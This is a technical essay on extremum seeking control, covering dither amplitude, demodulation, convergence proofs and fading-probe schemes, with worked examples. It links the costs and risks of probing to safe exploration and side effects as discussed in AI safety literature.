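# Agents that learn their objective by perturbing the world: extremum seeking and the safety costs of probing

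## How an agent can learn its objective by disturbing the world

Extremum seeking is a branch of control engineering in which machines find their own best setting by experiment, without being given a formula for their performance. The machine shifts a setting slightly, measures whether performance rose or fell, moves the setting in the better direction, and repeats this for as long as it runs. The idea dates from 1922, and a mathematical theory of when the search succeeds has existed since 2000. Oliveira (2026), in *Extremum Seeking Control*, compares the procedure to a cook who salts a soup, tastes it and salts it again.

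Other agents learn in much the same way. A shop may try a higher price partly to see what happens, and an AI model does something similar when its developers retrain it on its users' reactions. Unlike a machine working from a known formula, all of these agents have to act before they know whether the action is good.

### The basic loop

Suppose fuel flows into an engine at a constant rate while a throttle controls how much air mixes with it. Some ratio of air to fuel gives the most torque, but that ratio shifts with altitude and other conditions, and the designer has no equation for it. Draper and Li (1953), in the patent *Control System*, described three devices that find the ratio without one. In one device, a generator makes the throttle oscillate slightly in a regular wave, and the torque oscillates in response. A circuit multiplies the torque's oscillation by the original wave, smooths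 the product, and feeds the result to a motor that turns the throttle.

The multiplication shows which way the motor should turn. With too little air, opening the throttle raises the torque, so throttle and torque rise and fall together and their product is positive on average. With too much air, opening the throttle lowers the torque, and the average is negative. At the best ratio, the torque barely responds, so the average is close to zero and the motor hardly moves.

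Engineers call the small added wave the *dither*. Its largest distance from the current setting is the *amplitude*, written a. Schweitzer, Volz and DeLuca (1966) gave the name "dither" to a component that swung an engine's spark timing between narrow preset limits in *Control System to Optimize Engine Power*. A dither is one kind of *probe*, which is any change an agent makes at least partly to learn from the response. Multiplying the response by the dither signal is called *demodulation*, a term borrowed from radio.

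The mathematics takes a few steps. Let u be the current setting, g(u) the performance it gives, and a sin ωt the dither, where ω fixes how fast it swings. For a small dither, performance is roughly g(u) + a g′(u) sin ωt, where g′(u) is the slope of the performance curve at u. Multiply this by sin ωt and take the mean over one full swing. The g(u) term vanishes, because a sine wave spends as much time below zero as above it. The square of a sine wave has a mean of one half, which leaves

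mean of g(u + a sin ωt) · sin ωt ≈ (a/2) g′(u).

The constant multiplying the slope varies between texts. Tan, Moase and colleagues, in *Extremum Seeking From 1922 To 2010*, divide by *a* and get half the slope. Dewasme and Vande Wouwer (2025), in *Principles and Applications of Model-free Extremum Seeking*, multiply by *a* sin ωt instead of sin ωt and get *a*²/2 times the slope. The sign, which gives the direction, is the same in every version.

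This signal is faint compared with the swings around it. Suppose the performance curve is g(u) = 10 − (u − 3)², which peaks at 3, and the probe has an amplitude of 0.1. At a setting of 2, the slope is 2 and the mean product is 0.1, which moves the setting slowly upward. At a setting of 4, the mean is −0.1. But at a setting of 2, the product swings between about −9 and +9 in every cycle, because performance is about 9 and the multiplication keeps flipping its sign. Designers often add a filter that removes the constant part of the measurement, as described in MathWorks' *Extremum Seeking Control*, the documentation for a commercial version of the loop. With or without the filter, the setting has to drift slowly enough for the swings to cancel.

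*Averaging* is the mathematical technique that justifies ignoring the swings. It replaces a fast oscillating system with its mean behaviour over one period and bounds the error. Tan and colleagues require the process to settle quickly compared with the dither, and the dither to swing quickly compared with the drift of the setting, so a slow process makes the search very slow. Dewasme and Vande Wouwer simulated a tank of microalgae in which the controller adjusted the inflow of fresh medium. One swing of their dither lasted about twelve and a half days, and the search took about 40 days. The tank then kept oscillating around its best operating point because the dither never stopped.

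Demodulation also separates the agent's own effect from everything else that moves the measurement. An engine's torque varies for many reasons, but most of them do not vary in step with the dither, so their effects average out over enough cycles. Draper and Li therefore wanted a searching frequency below the engine's rapid irregularities and above slow changes such as a climb in altitude. Tan and colleagues warn that the controller may infer the wrong direction if an outside disturbance moves in step with the dither. The dither works like the treatment in a controlled experiment, which also fails when something else changes along with the treatment.

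### Two meanings of an unknown objective

At any moment, the engine controller has only a throttle setting and a rough estimate of the slope of g there. It never obtains the formula for g, so it learns less than the phrase "learning its objective" suggests. As Oliveira notes, the designer needs to know in advance only whether the curve has a peak or a trough. The method works because an instrument continuously measures performance, in this case torque. The unknown part is how torque depends on the throttle.

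An objective can also be something a person wants but has not written down, and perhaps could not, so the agent has to infer it from what the person does. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) mentions one formal approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for results. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from someone's behaviour, and in the cooperative version an agent and a human work together towards the human's goals. The paper also proposes giving an agent a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single fixed reward.

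The agent cannot measure a person's aim directly. It sees a choice or a correction, and needs a theory of how aims produce such behaviour before it can conclude anything. If the theory is wrong, more observations may only make the agent more confident in the wrong objective. People can also change their behaviour because they are being tested, whereas testing an engine does not normally change its torque curve. The mathematics of dither and averaging assumes a measured performance signal, so applying it to a hidden human aim requires a further argument that the person's behaviour tracks the aim.

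In practice the two situations overlap. Draper and Li conceded that the output to maximise was partly a matter of choice. It could be power, torque or, for an aircraft in steady conditions, speed. Schweitzer and colleagues tuned their engine for power because the point of best power "usually is also the point of best fuel economy". For an owner who cares about fuel, power is a substitute objective that works as long as the two points coincide. Some AI research starts from this gap between the objective a system is given and the one people want. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes inverse reward design, a method that treats the designer's reward function as incomplete, and credits it with avoiding some unwanted damage.

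### From a tram to a theorem

The French engineer Maurice Leblanc published the first known version of the loop in 1922. He wanted to power a tram from an overhead line without contact. Changes in the air gap between line and tram pushed the circuit out of resonance, so his controller adjusted an onboard inductance to keep the transferred power at its maximum. Oliveira counts this among the earliest known implementations, but Tan and colleagues found neither analysis nor a practical trial in Leblanc's paper and suspect that nobody ever built the device.

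Soviet researchers took up the subject during the Second World War. Draper and Li's 1951 paper on ignition timing was probably the first in English. Inventors produced many variants over the next two decades, under names such as "hill-climbing systems", but had little theory for them. In their patent, Draper and Li called a detailed analysis by conventional methods "difficult if not impossible", since the device works by repeatedly crossing a peak, where a straight-line approximation of the curve is useless.

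From about 1970, most theorists of adaptive control, the study of controllers that adjust themselves, moved to other problems, though industrial uses kept multiplying. Theoretical work revived when Krstic and Wang (2000) published what they described as the first stability proof for an extremum-seeking scheme, in *Stability of extremum seeking feedback for general nonlinear dynamic systems*. They had announced it at a conference in 1997, in *Design and stability analysis of extremum seeking feedback for general nonlinear systems*. Tan and colleagues mention an older stability analysis, but of a very special scheme. Krstic and Wang's proof covers general nonlinear systems with their own internal dynamics, provided that the steady states have a performance peak and that a controller can hold the system near them. It combines averaging with singular perturbation analysis, which treats the fast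 and slow parts of a system separately. It guarantees that the search ends up near the optimum, within a distance that the designer can shrink by tuning.

The theory grew quickly after that. Tan and colleagues counted more publications on extremum seeking in the decade from 2000 than in all the years before it. But in 2025, Dewasme and Vande Wouwer still found far more simulations than real trials. Oliveira lists optimisation under safety constraints among the open problems, because real machinery "cannot freely explore every possible operating condition".

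### Why a probe is a safety problem

AI researchers have encountered the same difficulty. Amodei and colleagues describe five practical problems that could lead a machine-learning system to cause accidents, two of which apply directly to probing. *Safe exploration* is learning by trial without entering states that cause unacceptable harm. In their example, an office-cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. A *side effect* is a change in the world that the agent's measured objective does not include. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across the room, and a vase stands in the way, it will probably knock the vase over.

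These terms date from 2016, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) restates both problems with the same robot. Amodei and colleagues trace side effects to a wrong objective, which would do harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. But harmful exploration can happen under a good objective, because the agent has not learned enough yet. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated test environments, therefore says an agent should respect its safety constraints during normal operation and during the initial learning period, which never ends for an extremum seeker with a permanent dither.

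A probe is useful only if the agent does not already know its outcome. If one of the possible outcomes is a disaster, the agent may find that out by causing it. Amodei and colleagues observe that common exploration rules include no safeguard against this, since they pick actions at random or treat unfamiliar actions optimistically.

Demodulation extracts only the response of g, so damage to any other quantity does not affect the signal that steers the agent. Even damage to g can go undetected if it builds up slowly. The test-signal device in the 1953 patent has a filter that passes only the frequency of the test wave, and gradual engine wear from constant fluttering would not appear at that frequency. There is also little reason to expect unmeasured effects to be harmless on balance. Amodei and colleagues argue that side effects tend to be bad because they disturb what people have already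 arranged roughly to their liking.

The smooth, reversible effects of a small sinusoidal dither largely cancel over a cycle, because a sine wave goes down as far as it goes up. Effects with a threshold do not cancel, so a circuit breaker that trips at the top of the swing stays open at the bottom. Oliveira's cook has the same problem, since he can add salt but cannot take it out, and an overshoot ends the experiment. Shrinking the dither helps only up to a point, because Draper and Li wanted the variation to be large enough to stand out above the noise.

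They also found that the search could be unsafe within its ordinary range, because an engine may misfire or detonate if the mixture becomes too lean or the spark comes too early. So they added "limit controls", a misfire detector and a detonation detector, either of which reversed the motor at once. Amodei and colleagues describe the same kind of remedy for a learning helicopter, a hard-coded climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. They think such rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. The engine rule is also limited because it responds only after a misfire has begun, although that is usually tolerable for an engine.

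Whether a probe is acceptable depends on what the agent perturbs, what it measures, how large the probe is, who bears the losses and risks, and what the safety guarantee assumes. In Draper and Li's engine, the device perturbs the air supply or the spark and measures torque. It does this over a range wide enough to find the peak but narrow enough to avoid large swings in output. The operator constantly loses a little torque and risks a stall. In 1950, no theorem supported the device. Its safety depended on working detectors, a reversal that came soon enough, and the inventors' belief that the only danger was too lean a mixture or too early a spark.

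Little published work studies these questions for AI agents in terms of extremum seeking. It is therefore an inference that a guarantee for an engine also holds for an AI agent, and the inference fails wherever the agent or the people around it violate one of the guarantee's assumptions.

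## A one-variable search: convergence and the size of the dither

A designer who builds the basic loop has three numbers to choose: the amplitude of the dither, its frequency, and the *learning gain*, which fixes how fast the setting moves for a given measured slope. In their 2010 survey, Tan and colleagues simulated a small example that shows how the three numbers interact. It has one setting, u, and a performance curve with two humps:

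g(u) = e^(−(u − 3)²/0.5) + 1.5 e^(−(u − 5)²/1.5)

Tan and colleagues compare the problem to finding the valve timing that makes an engine most efficient. The performance curve has a lower peak of 1.12 at position 3.08 and a higher peak of 1.50 at 5.00, with a valley of 0.85 between them at 3.79, but the controller is given none of these values. It sends its commands through an actuator with a bandwidth of 100 radians per second, so the true position lags the commanded one by about a hundredth of a second.

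### Which peak the search finds

Tan and colleagues set the dither frequency to 10 radians per second, the amplitude to 0.1 and the learning gain to 0.001, and started the search from several settings. Each run climbed to a local peak. According to the formula, a search that starts below the valley at 3.79 ends near 3.08, and one that starts above it ends near 5.00. A search that begins at 3.5 therefore reaches a value of only 1.12, and its measurements don't show that a setting less than two units away would give 1.50.

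The search moves faster where the curve is steeper. At a starting setting of 7, the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of about −0.28, so the setting moves by only 0.00014 a second. By the averaged equation, the search takes about 6,200 seconds, or almost 10,000 dither cycles, to come within 0.1 of the peak.

A higher learning gain makes the search converge faster. Near the higher peak, the remaining distance shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 1,000 seconds at a gain of 0.001, and every 100 seconds at a gain of 0.01. But at 0.01, Tan and colleagues saw small oscillations in the setting itself, on top of the dither. These come from the wide swings of the demodulated signal. The swings barely move the setting at low gain, but they move it by about 0.015 either way at a gain of 0.01, and by about 0.15, more than the dither, at 0.1.

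*Small-Gain Analysis of Robust Event-Triggered Extremum Seeking for Scalar Maps* (2026) traces this kind of oscillation to the dither and to the constant height of the curve, which a filter can remove. Tan and colleagues added filters at a gain of 0.1 and found that they made the oscillations much smaller without directly affecting the speed of convergence.

### Why the three speeds have to differ

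In the example, the actuator settles in about 0.01 seconds, one swing of the dither takes 0.63 seconds, and the setting takes about 1,000 seconds to get close to the peak. The search requires this order, with the plant (the machine under control) fastest and the learning slowest.

The plant must respond faster than the dither changes so that each performance reading reflects the current setting rather than an earlier one. At a dither frequency of 10, the actuator lags by about 6 degrees of the dither's cycle, and 99% of the useful signal remains. At a frequency of 100, the lag would be 45 degrees and half the signal would be lost. In a plant with a longer delay, the lag can exceed 90 degrees, which gives the product the wrong sign and moves the search steadily away from the peak.

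The dither in turn has to outpace the learning, or its swings will not cancel.

The proof uses these gaps one at a time. It first treats the plant as settled, replacing the true position with the steady position for the current command. The resulting error is a starting transient that dies out quickly, plus a lag that the designer can shrink by slowing the dither and the learning.

The next step is averaging over one swing. With ε for the learning gain, what remains is

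du/dt ≈ (ε/2) · (g′(u) + error),

where the error shrinks with the amplitude.

We must still show that following this slope leads to the peak. Let u* be the best setting. The squared distance (u − u*)² changes at the rate ε (u − u*) (g′(u) + error). On a curve with a single peak, the slope is positive to the left of u* and negative to the right, so (u − u*) g′(u) is negative everywhere except at the peak. The distance therefore shrinks as long as the slope is larger than the error. Close to the peak, the slope becomes smaller than the error, and the distance may stop shrinking. The theorem therefore establishes only *practical convergence*, meaning that the search ends as close to the optimum as the designer likes, but not exactly at it.

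### The theorem and the order of its constants

Krstic and Wang's proof of 2000 covered searches that start close enough to the optimum, without saying how close that is. Tan, Nešić and Mareels (2005), in *On Non-Local Stability Properties of Extremum Seeking Control*, removed that restriction under somewhat stronger assumptions. Their theorem starts from two distances: how far from the optimum the search may begin, and how near it must end. The designer then chooses the constants in a fixed order:

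1. an amplitude small enough for those two distances;
2. a learning gain, as a fraction of the dither frequency, small enough for that amplitude;
3. a dither frequency low enough for the plant, given the other two.

Every search that starts within the larger distance then ends within the smaller one. The designer chooses the amplitude first because it determines how well the averaged signal matches the true slope, and slowing the loop later cannot correct a mismatch. Each further choice makes the search slower. Because the gain is a fraction of the frequency, a slower dither also slows learning.

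The theorem assumes that, for every fixed setting, the plant has exactly one steady state and returns to it from any starting point. This is false of the bioreactor in a later section. The theorem also assumes that the performance curve has one peak and no other flat points. The 2010 version also allows bounded disturbances if they are uncorrelated with the dither. The two-humped curve fails the single-peak assumption, so only a regional version of the result applies to it.

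The theorem is weak support for a safety argument because it shows only that suitable constants exist, not what they are. Tan and colleagues note that one could extract estimates from the 2005 proof, but that these would typically be "very conservative". The estimates also depend on a curve that the designer does not know. Some later work does give figures. *On Delay-robustness of Extremum Seeking of Nonlinear Static Maps with Small Disturbance* (2026), for example, derives upper limits on the dither period and on the delay that the loop can tolerate.

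*Extremum Seeking (ES) is Practically Stable Whenever Model-Based ES is Stable* (McNamee, Nili Ahmadabadi and Krstić, 2025) describes a common way of tuning by trial, in which the designer picks an amplitude, sets the speeds, sees where the search ends up, and reduces the amplitude if that is too far from the optimum. The designer therefore makes the widest probes first, when they know least about the machine.

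The theorem's other weakness is that it mainly covers where the search ends. It bounds the distance from the optimum during the search only by an unspecified function of the starting distance, so a search can satisfy the theorem and still pass through a setting that damages the machine.

### What a larger amplitude costs and what it buys

At the optimum, the dither keeps pushing the setting off the peak. If the curve bends downward there with curvature k (the second derivative with its sign reversed), a displacement of a sin ωt costs (k/2) a² sin² ωt. Averaged over a swing, this gives

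standing loss ≈ k a²/4.

At the ends of each swing, the loss is k a²/2, twice the average. The higher peak in the example has a curvature of about 2, so an amplitude of 0.1 lowers performance by 0.005 on average, a third of one per cent of the best performance. If the setting were an engine's valve timing, the loss would be extra fuel burned for as long as the dither ran. Tripling the amplitude makes the loss nine times as large, or 3 per cent of the best performance.

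A larger dither also distorts the slope. Expanding g(u + a sin ωt) one step further than before, multiplying by sin ωt and averaging gives (a/2) g′(u) + (a³/16) g′′′(u). Dividing by a/2 turns this into an estimate of the slope:

estimated slope ≈ g′(u) + a² g′′′(u)/8.

The extra term measures how lopsided the curve is. The search stops where the estimate is zero, about a² g′′′/(8k) from the true peak, on the side where the curve falls more gently. The higher peak in the example is almost symmetric, so its shift is negligible. The lower peak has the other peak on its right, so an amplitude of 0.3 moves the stopping point about 0.017 to the right.

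A larger dither amplitude, a, gives the designer a clearer signal. Suppose each performance reading carries an independent random error with standard deviation σ, and the controller combines n readings spread evenly over the cycle. The random error in the estimated slope then has variance 2σ²/(a²n). In continuous time, the variance is likewise proportional to 1/(a²T), where T is the measurement time. Halving the amplitude therefore means measuring four times as long for the same precision.

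The formulas give these values for the two-humped curve. The last column assumes that readings have an error of 0.1 and that the slope must be accurate to 0.1, which is the size of the slope 0.05 away from the higher peak.

| Amplitude | Standing loss at the higher peak | Shift of the lower peak | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00125 | 0.0005 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.017 | 22 |

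Multiplying the standing loss by the number of readings gives about 1 in every row, because the amplitude cancels. A smaller dither does not make the slope cheaper to learn. It spreads the same loss over a longer time, though its worst moment is milder. Where a brief deep excursion does more harm than a long shallow one, that is a reason to keep the dither small. (The total bill over a long run is the subject of the section on price experiments.)

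Two simulations in the 2005 paper, identical except for dither amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.4, show the same tradeoff. The smaller dither brought performance much closer to its maximum, but more slowly. The performance curve in that example is −(θ + 2)⁴, where θ is the setting. Its curvature at the peak is zero, which, strictly speaking, violates one of the theorem's assumptions. For such a peak, the standing loss at amplitude a is 3a⁴/8, so halving the amplitude cuts it from about 0.15 to about 0.01.

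Even a large disturbance does little harm if it is uncorrelated with the dither. In another example from the 2010 survey, Tan and colleagues added a wave of amplitude 1 to an output that is about 1.5 at the optimum. The wave's frequency was more than nine times the dither's, and the search still settled near the optimum.

A disturbance of size b in step with a dither of size a adds a false slope of b/a, however long the controller measures. With a dither of 0.1, a disturbance of only 0.01 looks like a slope of 0.1 and holds the setting 0.05 away from the higher peak. A smaller dither increases the error. Suttner and Dashkovskiy (2020), in *Robustness properties of a large-amplitude, high-frequency extremum seeking control scheme*, warn that such resonance can destroy stability, and that earlier proofs relied on the assumption that it doesn't occur. They prove that a different scheme, with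 a strong and fast dither, tolerates disturbances even at the dither's frequencies.

### Crossing a lower peak

Engineers had long noticed in simulations that a large dither sometimes carries a search over a low peak to a higher one. Suttner, Ebenbauer and Dashkovskiy (2026), in *Global Extremum Seeking With Double Integrators in the Presence of Local Extrema*, explain this by showing that the search climbs a blurred copy of the performance curve. The copy replaces the value at each setting with a weighted average over all settings within one dither amplitude, with the most weight in the middle. A hump that is narrow compared with the dither disappears in the blur. *Characterizing the learning dynamics in extremum seeking* (2018) had already found that the search follows an averaged slope, and Mimmo, Marconi and Notarstefano (2022), in *Uniform non-convex optimisation via Extremum Seeking*,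 proved that a well-known scheme converges to the global optimum despite local ones.

The dither's amplitude therefore partly determines what the agent maximizes. With a tiny dither, the agent climbs the curve it measures, but a large dither makes it climb a smoothed version whose highest point may be somewhere else.

Suttner and colleagues tested this on the curve −θ⁴ + (8/15)θ³ + (6/5)θ² + 10, which has a local peak of 10.19 at θ = −0.6 and a global peak of 10.73 at θ = 1. They started the search at −1, so it had to pass the local peak to reach the global one. With a dither amplitude of 0.4, the search got stuck near −0.5. With an amplitude of 0.7, it passed the local peak but settled near 0.8 instead of 1, because a dither that large adds a noticeable bias.

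The controller gained little from the crossing while the dither lasted. Around that resting point, the formula gives an average performance of 10.23, compared with 10.19 at the lower peak without dither. Once in every swing, performance drops to about 9.57, below the valley between the peaks. To gain more from the crossing, the controller has to reduce its dither afterwards, as the next section describes.

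The curve comes from *On Global Extremum Seeking In The Presence Of Local Extrema* by Tan, Nešić and colleagues (2009), which gave the first rigorous analysis of the effect. They let the amplitude shrink during the run. The search reached the global peak when the amplitude started at 3, but ended at the local peak when it started at 1 and shrank at the same rate. An amplitude of 1 is enough to erase the local peak, but the dither faded before the search had got past it. The paper gives the necessary amplitude as 0.877, but its own formula for the averaged slope gives about 0.62, which is consistent with the later success at 0.7.

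A dither of amplitude 3 around a setting of −1 reaches from −4 to 2. The curve's value is about −75 at −3 and about −261 at −4. This is harmless in a simulation, but an engine with a comparable drop in performance would stall or break on the first swing. A designer who wants a dither large enough to cross local peaks has to know beforehand that its whole range is safe.

The search can also settle on a lower peak. Tan and colleagues proved in 2009 that, for fourth-degree polynomials with a single highest peak, a large and slowly shrinking dither always leads to that peak. For sixth-degree polynomials, their conditions for reaching the highest peak held in more than 80% of the cases they tried, and for eighth-degree ones in about 60%. In one sixth-degree counterexample, the highest peak is at −0.8985. A sine-wave dither takes the search to a slightly lower peak at 0.8951, but a square-wave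 dither takes it to the highest one. The designer does not know the curve, and so cannot tell in advance which shape to use. Suttner and colleagues add that a suitable amplitude depends on the width and depth of the local peaks, which are also unknown.

### Faster searches and a more general proof

The theorems of 2000 and 2005 hold for gains that are "sufficiently small", which often means a very slow search. Bousquet and Slotine (2013), in *Large Gain Stability of Extremum Seeking and Higher-Order Averaging Theory*, worked out how much larger the gain can be. In their version of the loop, the controller multiplies the measurement by a gain η and by the dither wave. The search speed is proportional to a·η, where a is the dither amplitude, so raising either one speeds up the search, but the errors grow faster than the speed. One error term, proportional to η a³, is again the bias from lopsidedness.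 Another, proportional to a η³, comes from the setting moving too much within a swing. *Multivariable Extremum Seeking for Locally Lipschitz Objectives* (2026) divides the errors similarly for searches over many settings at once. The amplitude controls the bias, and the ratio of gain to frequency controls the averaging error.

From this, Bousquet and Slotine derive a design rule, which is to make a·η as large as possible while keeping each error within a chosen tolerance. At the lower peak of the two-humped curve, a tolerance of 0.01 for the bias would allow an amplitude of about 0.23. Applying the rule requires bounds on the curve and its derivatives, so the designer must know something about the objective. Rigorous bounds tend to make the search too conservative. Dropping the smallest error terms allows a faster search but gives up the formal guarantee. Bousquet and Slotine also consider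 machines that must stay close to the optimum at all times, not just on average. For these machines, the amplitude itself counts against the tolerance, so the perturbations must be much smaller.

McNamee and colleagues prove that a search converges practically if an idealised *model-based* controller, which uses the true slope and needs no dither, reaches the optimum from every starting point. The dither's amplitude must be small enough and its frequency high enough, and the averaged motion must approach the model-based motion as the amplitude shrinks, which the usual demodulation ensures. An engineer can therefore check one idealised system without analysing every possible dither. The result also covers flat peaks like that of −(θ + 2)⁴.

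Their theorem assumes that performance responds immediately to the setting, so it requires a fast dither, whereas the 2005 theorem requires a slow one. A plant with a lag still needs the settling argument. The theorem also doesn't help on the two-humped curve, because even a controller that knew the slope perfectly would stop at the lower peak.

One of their examples shows how weak a guarantee practical convergence can be. The search adjusts two settings to minimise θ₁⁴ + (θ₁ + θ₂)⁴, whose only minimum is at zero. With dither frequencies in the ratio 1 to 3 and amplitudes in the ratio 12 to 1, the averaged search is unstable at the minimum. If it starts even slightly away from that point, it spirals outward until it circles the minimum at a distance of 0.2427 times the amplitude. Shrinking the dither shrinks the circle, so the theorem holds, but the search never settles at the minimum.

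McNamee and colleagues also point out that a badly tuned ordinary search may do worse than circle. Because its speed depends on the size of the measurement, the setting could go to infinity in a finite time. They suggest passing the measurement through the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at large values. For a single setting, this caps the speed at twice the gain divided by the amplitude, however large the measurement is.

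## A search whose probe fades away

A constant dither reduces performance for as long as it runs, even after the search has found the peak. Letting the dither fade away reduces this loss but risks stopping the search too.

Suppose a controller searches the curve 10 − (u − 3)² from the first section, starting at a setting of 2, with a dither amplitude that fades as 0.1e^(−λt), where λ is the decay rate. If the controller keeps multiplying the measurement by sin ωt, the mean product is half the amplitude times the slope, so the signal that moves the setting fades too. With a decay rate of 0.1 per second and a learning gain of 0.1, the setting moves from 2 to about 2.1 according to the averaged equation and stops there, well short of the peak at 3. If the dither fades a hundred times more slowly, the setting gets within 0.00005 of the peak but never reaches it.

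### A claim of exact convergence that failed

In 2016, Wang, Chen and Ma published a scheme that adjusts the amplitude according to the measured output. They claimed exponential convergence to the optimum with no remaining oscillation. Atta and Guay showed in 2019 that the claim was wrong. Yilmaz, Diagne and Krstic write in *Exponential and Prescribed-Time Extremum Seeking with Unbiased Convergence* (2024) that the scheme can converge to a point that is not an optimum.

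Bhattacharjee and Subbarao (2020), in *Extremum Seeking Control with Attenuated Steady-State Oscillations*, describe the same kind of resting point in two schemes of their own. The dither amplitude there is zero, and the error in the setting is constant but not necessarily zero. Without a dither the controller cannot estimate the slope, so it can rest at any setting, and the optimum is one point on a continuous line of resting points. Exponential stability would require the loop to return to the optimum from every nearby start, but a loop that starts slightly off the peak with zero amplitude stays where it is.

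### Amplifying the response as the probe shrinks

Yilmaz, Diagne and Krstic multiply the dither by a factor α, which decays as e^(−λt), and also multiply the demodulation signal by 1/α, which grows at the same rate. The two factors cancel in the average, so the mean product equals the slope at the current setting, however small the dither has become.

Performance is flat at the peak, so once the search is close, the variation in performance shrinks like α². A high-pass filter isolates this variation by subtracting a running average from the measurement. The factor 1/α grows without limit, but multiplying the filtered measurement by it still gives a signal that shrinks like α. The filter must keep up with the α² decay, so its rate must exceed 2λ.

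The other requirement concerns the learning gain ε. If the loop has no additional low-pass filter, Yilmaz and colleagues need

ε > λ/k,

where k is the curvature at the peak. They summarise this as learning having to outpace the waning of the probe. On a quadratic curve, the averaged distance d from the peak shrinks at the rate εk, while the probe shrinks at the rate λ. Their ratio therefore changes as

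d/α ∝ e^((λ − εk)t).

The curve 10 − (u − 3)² has a curvature of 2, so a decay rate of 0.1 requires a gain above 0.05. Suppose the search starts at a distance of 1 from the peak, with a probe amplitude of 0.1. After 60 seconds, the amplitude has fallen to 0.00025. With a gain of 0.1, the averaged distance from the peak is about 0.000006 by then, far smaller than the amplitude. With a gain of 0.02, the distance is 0.09, more than 350 times the amplitude.

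At the lower gain, the averaged equation still predicts a slow climb to the peak, but it no longer describes the real loop well. The filter's running average lags slightly behind the measurement, leaving an error proportional to d², which demodulation turns into swings proportional to d²/α. These swings cancel over a cycle only while they are small compared with d. Their size relative to d is proportional to d/α, which grows without bound below the threshold, so the swings eventually overwhelm the slope signal and can drive the setting away from the peak.

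The proof works with the ratio d/α for the same reason. Averaging shows that the ratio stays bounded, and since α goes to zero, d must too. So practical convergence of the ratio gives exact convergence of the setting. The setting approaches the optimum at the rate λ, and performance approaches its best value at 2λ. The classical search also converges exponentially, as Oliveira's *Extremum Seeking Control* notes, but only to a neighbourhood of the optimum.

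### The simulated vehicle

Yilmaz and colleagues tested the scheme in simulation on a point-mass vehicle in a plane. The vehicle controls its velocity but has no information about its position. It measures only the strength of a signal,

1 − (x₁ + 1)² − 0.5(x₂ + 1)²,

whose source is at (−1, −1). The dither is a small circle, 5 radians per second, added to the vehicle's path. The learning gain was 0.1 in both directions and λ was 0.045, so the circle's radius halved about every 15 seconds.

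With a constant radius of 0.3, the vehicle never stopped circling the source. With a constant radius of 0.06, it got closer, but first it moved away from the source at high speed. Demodulation divides by the radius, so making the circle five times smaller makes the controller respond five times as strongly, including to the starting transient. With the fading circle, the vehicle started slowly and converged on the source.

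The gain of 0.1 left little room for error. This version of the controller needs a gain above λ divided by the signal's coefficient in each direction, so the minimum is 0.045 for x₁ and 0.09 for x₂. If the signal had been a little over 10% flatter along x₂, 0.1 would have been too low.

The probe adds some travel, mostly at the beginning, when the vehicle's circles are widest and it has learned least about its surroundings. The scheme does not keep the vehicle out of particular places along the way.

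### Arriving by a deadline

A second version reaches the source by a time T that the user chooses in advance. It runs the same search on a clock that speeds up without limit as T approaches. For the simulated vehicle, T was 30 seconds. By the formula, the fast clock reads 30 seconds after 15 real seconds and 270 seconds after 27. At 27 real seconds, the dither's frequency has risen from 5 to 500 radians per second.

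The vehicle followed the same path as before, only faster. Its velocity stayed bounded, but its acceleration was high. Under an older deadline scheme with a constant dither, the vehicle reached only the neighbourhood of the source, and its velocity grew without bound.

The deadline theorem assumes that performance responds to the setting immediately. A real machine responds with some lag, so a dither that keeps accelerating will eventually become too fast for it to follow. In *Unbiased Extremum Seeking for MPPT in Photovoltaic Systems*, Yilmaz, Foss and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a solar panel, where the setting was the duty cycle of a power converter (the fraction of the time its switch is on). They set the deadline at 6 seconds but stopped the run at 5 to keep the accelerating factor from growing too large. The panel reached high power sooner than with ordinary exponential fading,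 but the experiment did not test the last second before the deadline, when the factor would have been largest.

### Unknown curvature and noise

The theorems for both versions are local. They apply only if the search starts within some unspecified distance of the optimum and α starts close enough to zero. A designer therefore cannot use them to justify a wide initial dither that carries the search over a lower peak.

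The gain condition also depends on the curvature at the peak, which the search has not yet found. A designer can use a lower bound on the curvature instead. Jbara, Fridman and Yang (2026), in *Extremum Seeking of Static Maps*, take this approach for a search that works in discrete steps and tolerates long, varying measurement delays. They assume that the curvature lies in a known range and require the gain to satisfy the condition at the low end of that range. They also derive explicit limits on the step size. For a purely quadratic curve, the search can start as far from the peak as the designer likes, but this requires smaller steps. Longer delays also slow the search.

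Noise is a more basic obstacle, because it does not shrink as the search nears the peak. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that measurement noise keeps the filtered measurement from reaching zero, so the amplified signal may not stay bounded. Rounding errors from multiplying very large and very small numbers can have the same effect. At the vehicle's decay rate, the factor 1/α grows 90-fold in 100 seconds and about 8,000-fold in 200. Under steady noise, the setting's random wandering grows in the same proportion, so a search left running long enough would drift off the peak it had found.

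*Multivariable Extremum Seeking for Locally Lipschitz Objectives* recommends a lower learning gain when demodulation amplifies noise, at the cost of slower adaptation. Here the gain cannot go below λ/k, so a designer who wants less noise must also let the probe fade more slowly. (The section on price experiments takes up which rate of fading costs least under noise.)

A robot trial gives some evidence of how a fading dither performs outside simulation. In *Asymptotic, Exponential, and Prescribed-Time Unbiasing in Seeking of Time-Varying Extrema*, Yilmaz, Diagne and Krstic (2024) put a light sensor on a small wheeled robot and started it about 112 centimetres from the brightest point under a lamp. The robot ended up in light averaging 3,627 lux with a constant dither and 4,179 lux, 15% more, with a fading one. Sensor noise and the breadth of the bright patch kept it from getting closer.

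The constant dither in this comparison kept its full starting size, and a smaller one would have narrowed the gap. The experimenters argue that a smaller dither needs a higher gain to converge as quickly, which could require faster turns than the robot can make.

### When the optimum moves

A search that has stopped probing cannot detect that the optimum has moved. In another simulation, Yilmaz and colleagues moved the source from about (0.8, 1.0) through the origin to about (1, −1), and the vehicle with the fading dither lost track of it.

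When the source moves, averaging fails as the dither shrinks, even if there is no noise and the factor 1/α grows to compensate. The vehicle's distance from the source becomes very large relative to the dither, which is also why averaging fails when the learning gain is low.

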